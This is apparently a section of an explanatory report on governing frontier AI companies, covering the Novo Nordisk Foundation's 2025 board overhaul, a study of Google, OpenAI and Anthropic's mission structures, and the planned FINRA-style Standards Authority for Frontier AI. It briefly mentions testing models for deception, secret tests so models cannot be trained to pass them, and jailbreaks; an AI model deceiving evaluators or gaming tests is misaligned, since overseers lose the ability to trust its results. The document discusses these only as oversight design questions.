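The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes much more directly in 2025. Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly, and its shares had fallen 36% that year by late October. The foundation wanted to replace much of the company's board quickly, while the board wanted to keep most of its members and add a few people with new skills.

On October 21 Novo Nordisk announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave. Of the directors elected by shareholders, only Kasim Kutay, who runs the foundation's investment company, stayed on. Shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair on November 14 (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Sørensen was already the foundation's chair and had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016.

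The change took 24 days. No regulator had to approve it, and the staff, unlike OpenAI's in 2023, did not threaten to leave. BioSpace reported that an analyst called it "a bit of a coup". Sørensen disliked the word and said the directors had decided to resign because the two boards could not agree.

The dispute was about how to make more money. Sørensen complained that the old board had been slow to notice changes in the American market. He supported the new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, whose restructuring had already cut thousands of jobs. Analysts at BMO Capital Markets thought investors might welcome the new board. The foundation proved that it could replace directors, but not that it would do so to protect patients or research even if that reduced profit.

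Sørensen's two posts also create a conflict of interest, because the foundation may one day have to judge his performance as Novo Nordisk's chair, and he would be one of the people deciding. Deccan Herald reported that he was classified as "not independent" when he was nominated. He plans to serve only two or three years and find a successor, and has said the foundation does not want to govern this way in the future.

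In *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*, Kongskov (2026) reports that Majken Schultz, chair of the Carlsberg Foundation, told the Danish newspaper *Børsen* that the affair had confirmed her foundation's decision to take the opposite approach. She said the company needs to understand any "red lines" the foundation has. A safety body could follow that advice with little effort. Managers who know in advance what would make the body intervene have less reason to be shocked when it does, and can't easily claim that nobody warned them.

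### Do profitable foundations tell us anything about safety bodies?

Fried and Reiter think the examples of Hershey and Novo Nordisk should do little to reassure OpenAI's investors. The Hershey trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation need their companies to make money, so they usually want what other investors want. The law also requires Hershey's directors to put stockholders first, and Danish directors can be liable if they deliberately or negligently cause their company a loss. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must ignore investors' interests on safety matters.

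Fried and Reiter are persuasive on the main point. A century of cooperation between a foundation and investors who both want profit does not show what happens when a guardian wants to stop a profitable product. As they suggest, most of the other Danish foundations probably provide little evidence on this either.

But Fried and Reiter overstate how well these foundations' interests match those of other investors. They themselves say that the Novo Nordisk Foundation's control deters takeover bids and makes it nearly impossible for activist investors to force changes. Investors hoping for a high takeover price could lose a lot as a result. At Hershey, the attorney general and a judge gave weight to workers and a town, although the trustees insisted that their duty was to the school alone. Fried and Reiter concede in a footnote that the interests of the trust and other investors do not align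 completely, and they cite research by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff that found evidence of costs from the trust's control.

Many foundation boards that choose their own successors have kept control for generations without ruining their companies. This answers a common objection to guardians, that nobody can safely give such a board lasting control. It is uncertain whether a board whose mission conflicts with profit could last as long.

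Another important difference is how much outside money the companies need. Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies carry little debt, which probably makes them less dependent on outsiders. AI companies need enormous amounts of capital for chips and data centers. A foundation that owns a steadily profitable drug company can therefore ignore an impatient investor more easily than a trust can ignore an AI company's funders.

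### Three AI companies compared

A November 2026 study by Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, centers on dependence on outside capital. She wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI and the public interest, and it appeared on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Lévesque compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic because all three promise to benefit humanity but have different legal structures.

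Google belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation, Alphabet, and has no body like OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust to protect its mission. Lévesque compares the three companies' legal structures with their practices, including how they raise money, and concludes that when mission and finances conflict, all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". If legal structure had a strong effect, one would expect their responses to differ.

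She attributes this largely to the cost of AI. Even after rapid growth, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A company in that position has to keep investors interested, regardless of the commitments in its charter.

Three companies are enough to support part of her conclusion. The study's announcement, Lévesque (2026), in *Coming Soon*, says that structure "alone does not force AI companies to walk the walk". A single company that broke its mission despite an elaborate structure would show that. Anthropic is a reasonable candidate because it dropped its promise of a unilateral pause.

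The same announcement makes a much stronger claim, that such structures "cannot withstand financial pressure". Evidence from three companies can't establish that, because they compete for the same engineers, buy similar chips and need money at the same time. Their similar behavior may reflect those pressures more than any weakness shared by all legal structures. Some of the structures, such as the trust's majority on Anthropic's board, have also barely operated.

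Her claim about "any tensions" has possible exceptions too, such as the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested and Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. None of these decisions is known to have cost the company much, but almost any cautious decision can be explained as good for long-term profits. A better test would be whether companies with guardians make decisions they expect to lose money on more often than companies without guardians do. Outsiders would need internal estimates and records of vetoes to run this test.

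Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken companies' incentives to put their mission first. But she also expects listings to give outsiders new ways to hold companies to their commitments, through shareholder activism and the stricter duties that securities law imposes on listed companies.

Shareholder activism will be difficult at Anthropic because the founders can win any ordinary vote. Activists could still ask awkward questions in public and persuade large investors to join them. Investors who want faster growth can use the same methods.

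Securities law may help more, because it punishes companies for misleading investors. A company takes a legal risk if it tells investors that an independent committee can stop a dangerous release when the committee has no such power. But the law mainly requires honesty about the business, so a company can comply by warning investors plainly that it might put growth ahead of safety. Its lawyers may also advise it to promise less.

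## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and other jointly funded bodies

In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to found a safety body together, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced models. The three companies compete for customers and engineers, so a body that all three pay for might be harder for one company to control than Meta's Oversight Board, which depends on Meta alone.

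One company has less power to defund a body when several share the cost. The invented testing institute got $18 million of its $20 million annual income from one company. If three companies each paid $6 million instead, it would still have 70% of its income after one of them withdrew, enough for about 42 of its 60 staff.

But having several sponsors protects a body's independence only when the sponsors want different things. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid agencies to rate them. The agencies had many clients, but all of them wanted high ratings. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call this arrangement the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. Google might gladly pay for a test that could expose weaknesses in OpenAI's security, but all three sponsors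 might resent a rule that adds two months to every release.

### From an essay to an industry plan

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body on July 14, 2026. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

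In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggested that industry provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive engineers and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, but he did not say whether they would form a majority. The body would test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Eventually it would write its own secret tests, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

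At first, companies would voluntarily share models "up to 30 days before release". Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording sets no minimum, so a company that shared a model two days before launch could say it had complied. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could release a frontier model in the United States only if it had passed them.

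Hassabis was not the first to suggest this. Thomas (2026) says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he proposed something similar in April, and Google had endorsed the FINRA model in a policy paper in June. But Hassabis's essay won praise from people who rarely agree, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who usually opposes regulating technology, thought the proposal was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly.

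The Trump administration was already considering its own version. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The companies had reason to want more predictable oversight. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at the government's request.

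On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027.

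Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight, but the government's plan stalled. A draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A Chinese summary of The Information's story, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both explanations could be right, since the two executives may have influenced officials. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

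The authority does not seem to have launched or published a charter by early December 2026.

### What it would do, and who might run it

The working group has four main tasks in mind for the authority, according to 李. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made, and certify outside auditors.

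Incident-reporting rules could be useful quite quickly. OpenAI, for example, had publicly disclosed only some of the testing incidents it later acknowledged to California's investigators. A common rule would at least define what companies must report and make such gaps easier to notice.

The group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some models, but some members doubted that it had enough resources. The group also had not settled who could join or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

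The group considered people from both parties for the top jobs, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. It also considered Beth Barnes, who founded the testing nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers. It had not yet approached all of them, and some may no longer be candidates.

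Barnes and Christiano have the technical knowledge that Anthropic's trustees lack, but each would bring a conflict of interest. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Barnes's organization, METR, already assesses OpenAI's models, so she might advise on the standards for certifying METR. The authority could handle this by keeping each of them out of particular decisions, which would be easier than finding equally qualified people with no such ties.

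### Why brokers can't walk away from FINRA

FINRA's board has 23 seats: twelve for "public" governors, ten for people from the industry and one for the chief executive. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage or a self-regulatory body. FINRA's bylaws (*Composition and Qualifications of the Board*) also require public governors to outnumber industry governors.

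This majority is thin. If the chief executive sides with the industry governors, they need only one public governor to win a vote twelve to eleven. The full board also appoints the public governors from a nominating committee's list, so industry governors help choose the people who are supposed to outvote them. FINRA limits governors to two consecutive three-year terms. Its chair can come from a brokerage, and in May 2026 the chair was Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial (FINRA, 2026).

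Compulsory membership probably does more for FINRA's independence than its board does. Belonging to FINRA is "practically indispensable" for most brokerages, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, so a brokerage that resents a fine or a fee can't quit and carry on with its business. It therefore can't punish FINRA by withholding money, as Meta can do to the Oversight Board by letting its funding run down.

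FINRA needs the SEC's approval for new rules, and Thomas notes that the SEC may also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" existing ones. Congress expanded the SEC's powers over self-regulators in 1975, according to the Cato Institute. A firm that FINRA penalizes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

| | FINRA | The planned authority |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry governors | Not announced |
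| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerages | Voluntary |
| Money | Fees from firms that cannot leave and stay in business | From the AI companies, on terms not yet announced |
| Approval of rules | The SEC | No government agency |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the industry | Not announced |

The founders could easily copy FINRA's board by writing a majority of public members into the charter. They could partly copy its funding by signing contracts to fund the authority for several years. But they can't make anyone join or give their rules the force of law. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that FINRA works only because the SEC oversees it, and that the new authority is unlikely to get similar oversight.

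If any member can leave, one departure may lead to others. For example, if Google quit because its new model was about to fail a test, investors in OpenAI and Anthropic would ask why those companies were still following rules that a major competitor ignored.

Three founding companies have one advantage over a single sponsor: they can sign a contract with one another to keep paying and to hand over their models for testing. Each has lawyers and a commercial reason to enforce it against the others. Ben & Jerry's had no such partner. But if all three companies wanted to drop the same rule, they could release one another from the contract. To prevent that, an outside charity would also have to sign it, with a right to sue and enough money to do so.

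### FINRA's own record

FINRA has compulsory membership and federal supervision, but people who want strict enforcement still criticize it. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favoring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to follow the rules.

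FINRA also gained the power to label risky brokerages "restricted", as a warning to investors. It labeled no firms in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, using public records of complaints and disciplinary cases, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms on securities lawsuits, so it may be inclined to see misconduct, but zero is still strikingly low for a new power.

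These criticisms are about leniency, and the AI authority would probably be more lenient than FINRA. FINRA can expel a firm from the industry, but an AI company expelled by the authority could keep selling its models and would lose only the right to say it met the standards.

Thomas is more optimistic about enforcement. He points out that companies in a self-regulatory body want it to scrutinize their rivals, and that each rule burdens some members more than others, so at least one company usually gains when the body enforces it. His argument seems right for rules on subjects like cybersecurity, where one company may be well ahead, but it is less convincing for a rule that would delay everyone.

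### Would it shut out rivals?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that nobody disputes that AI needs guardrails, and that the dispute is over "who writes them". Gomez competes with these companies, so he has an interest in who writes the rules. His concern is still reasonable, because a company that helps to write the rules can choose ones that are easy for it to meet.

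The cost of testing is probably the smaller worry. Thomas notes that anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to test it, and Hassabis would exempt less capable models. But if testing a model cost $5 million, a young company might have to spend a large part of its savings, while Anthropic could pay with about an hour's revenue.

The rules themselves could do more damage. If the authority required every company to be able to withdraw a model after release, OpenAI could comply by switching off its servers, but a developer that lets people download its models could not. The safety argument for such a rule is serious, since nobody can recall a dangerous model from thousands of private computers. But the rule would also remove some of the founders' cheapest competitors, and a board with no open-source developers would have trouble convincing anyone that it adopted the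 rule only for safety.

According to 李, the working group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta and many open-source developers, though they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. They would avoid some costs for now but might be absent while the founders settle the basic definitions.

Thomas would have a government supervisor define "frontier company", because existing members would be tempted to choose a definition that favors them. He would also have companies elect the industry's governors instead of giving each company a seat. By contrast, the Agentic AI Foundation, which now owns the Model Context Protocol, guarantees seats to its eight top-paying members. Guaranteed seats matter less there, because anyone can copy the software, than they would at a body that may decide whose model counts as safe.

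### Who should pay for the rules?

Nguyen and colleagues have held senior technical posts at the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute. Their main advice is to divide the body's work into three parts and fund each one differently.

1. A body with no industry money defines what "safe" and "tested" mean.
2. AI companies pay for shared testing tools, and lend engineers to help build them.
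3. Institutions with a record of serving the public, such as the research organization RAND, run the evaluations.

The division makes financial sense, because writing standards mostly takes people, while testing also takes huge amounts of computing power. Companies would therefore pay for the most expensive part without paying the people who write the rules. However, money with no connection to AI might be difficult to find. The plan is for "no dollar generated by an AI company" to influence the standards, which would presumably rule out funding from the OpenAI Foundation.

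They also want each company to promise both money and access to its models, including those it uses only internally, in a single multi-year agreement. At present, evaluators usually get access one release at a time, under a confidentiality agreement, and the company can refuse.

Thomas would instead have Congress impose a levy on companies that sell computing power, with upper and lower limits set by law. AI developers would pay indirectly through higher prices, so none could threaten to withhold its share. The levy is a better solution to the funding problem than the multiyear agreements, but they are the closest substitute if Congress won't pass it.

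Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three, as at FINRA, and would require each new independent governor to win majority support from both groups. He thinks this would produce governors whom companies respect, and it may. But it would also let the industry governors reject anyone they expected to be difficult, even though the independent governors are meant to restrain them.

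Nguyen and colleagues raise some problems that FINRA never had to solve. A body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. It would also discover dangerous abilities that it could not safely make public, so they suggest deciding in advance which findings to publish, which to share only with the company and which to classify. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, who might otherwise see the body as a way to promote American companies. Because the science of testing is immature, they would certify a company's continuing procedures instead of declaring a model safe on a particular day.

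### Starting before Congress does

*Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) argues for a voluntary authority on grounds of speed, because frontier AI "moves on a different clock" from federal rulemaking. CAISI, the government's own testing center, has had unstable leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months, and the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

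Thomas adds that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies pay. He also thinks a private board could now be more independent of politics than a federal agency, since the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will.

Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accepts in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* that self-regulation could play a part. He draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulation can never replace public oversight, and he warns against rules that would favor "a few incumbent players and their investors". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, similarly understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but he wanted independent audits of companies' compliance and a clear plan for making the rules mandatory.

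Both sides, including Hassabis, want the tests to become compulsory. They differ mainly over whether a voluntary body would lead to a law or take its place. A person who had worked with an earlier industry group told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating new institutions that don't solve the problem. If the authority opens with well-known leaders and a long list of standards, some members of Congress will probably feel less need to act.

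A few steps could keep the voluntary period from being merely symbolic. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilization, to sponsor an antitrust-exempt agreement among AI companies. The companies would submit their testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and the government would buy AI only from companies that followed the approved guidelines. A company could still leave the agreement, but it would lose federal contracts.

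Antitrust law is an obstacle, because competitors that jointly decide when to release products may be breaking it. In late September Trump gathered AI executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the accord included internal and outside audits and board oversight, and that the administration was considering making it binding. Austin writes that the accord also seems to approve regular meetings among the companies to set safety standards. The next morning, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, revealed that the agency was investigating several of the signers.

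Trump had earlier threatened companies with the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI down. So the government would be watching the authority, but without published rules on what the authority may do. Its members might feel safe agreeing on how to report an accident, but much less safe agreeing to delay a model.

### Other ways of sharing the bill

AI companies already have one joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to Lawfare, every major American laboratory except Musk's xAI now belongs to it. Its member companies govern it, membership is voluntary, and it has no legal authority or government supervision.

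The Frontier Model Forum is useful for work on which the companies mostly agree. It recently published a framework on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and invited public comments until December 21, 2026. But it says it will review those comments "in consultation with our members", so the companies decide what to do with outsiders' suggestions, as is normal for a trade group. If the new authority had the same kind of board, it would be hard to say what the authority added, except perhaps running tests.

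AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, is much more careful about its donors. It restricts whose money it accepts, and when it launched in January 2026 it said its donors from frontier AI companies were current and former non-executive employees. This distinction is sensible because an engineer who stops donating cannot also cut off an auditor's access to a model. But engineers at these companies may own a lot of stock, so a large gift from one of them still deserves a public record. AVERI will probably also have less trouble than the tobacco-funded Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in finding researchers willing to work with it.

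The Youth AI Safety Institute reportedly takes money from both Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on OpenAI's success. Anthropic would have no reason to complain if the institute found that ChatGPT gave teenagers worse advice than Claude, but both funders might prefer a milder report if it found that young children should not use chatbots at all. A limit on how much any one company may give would not help in the second case. The institute would need to limit the share of its budget that comes from AI companies and their foundations combined.
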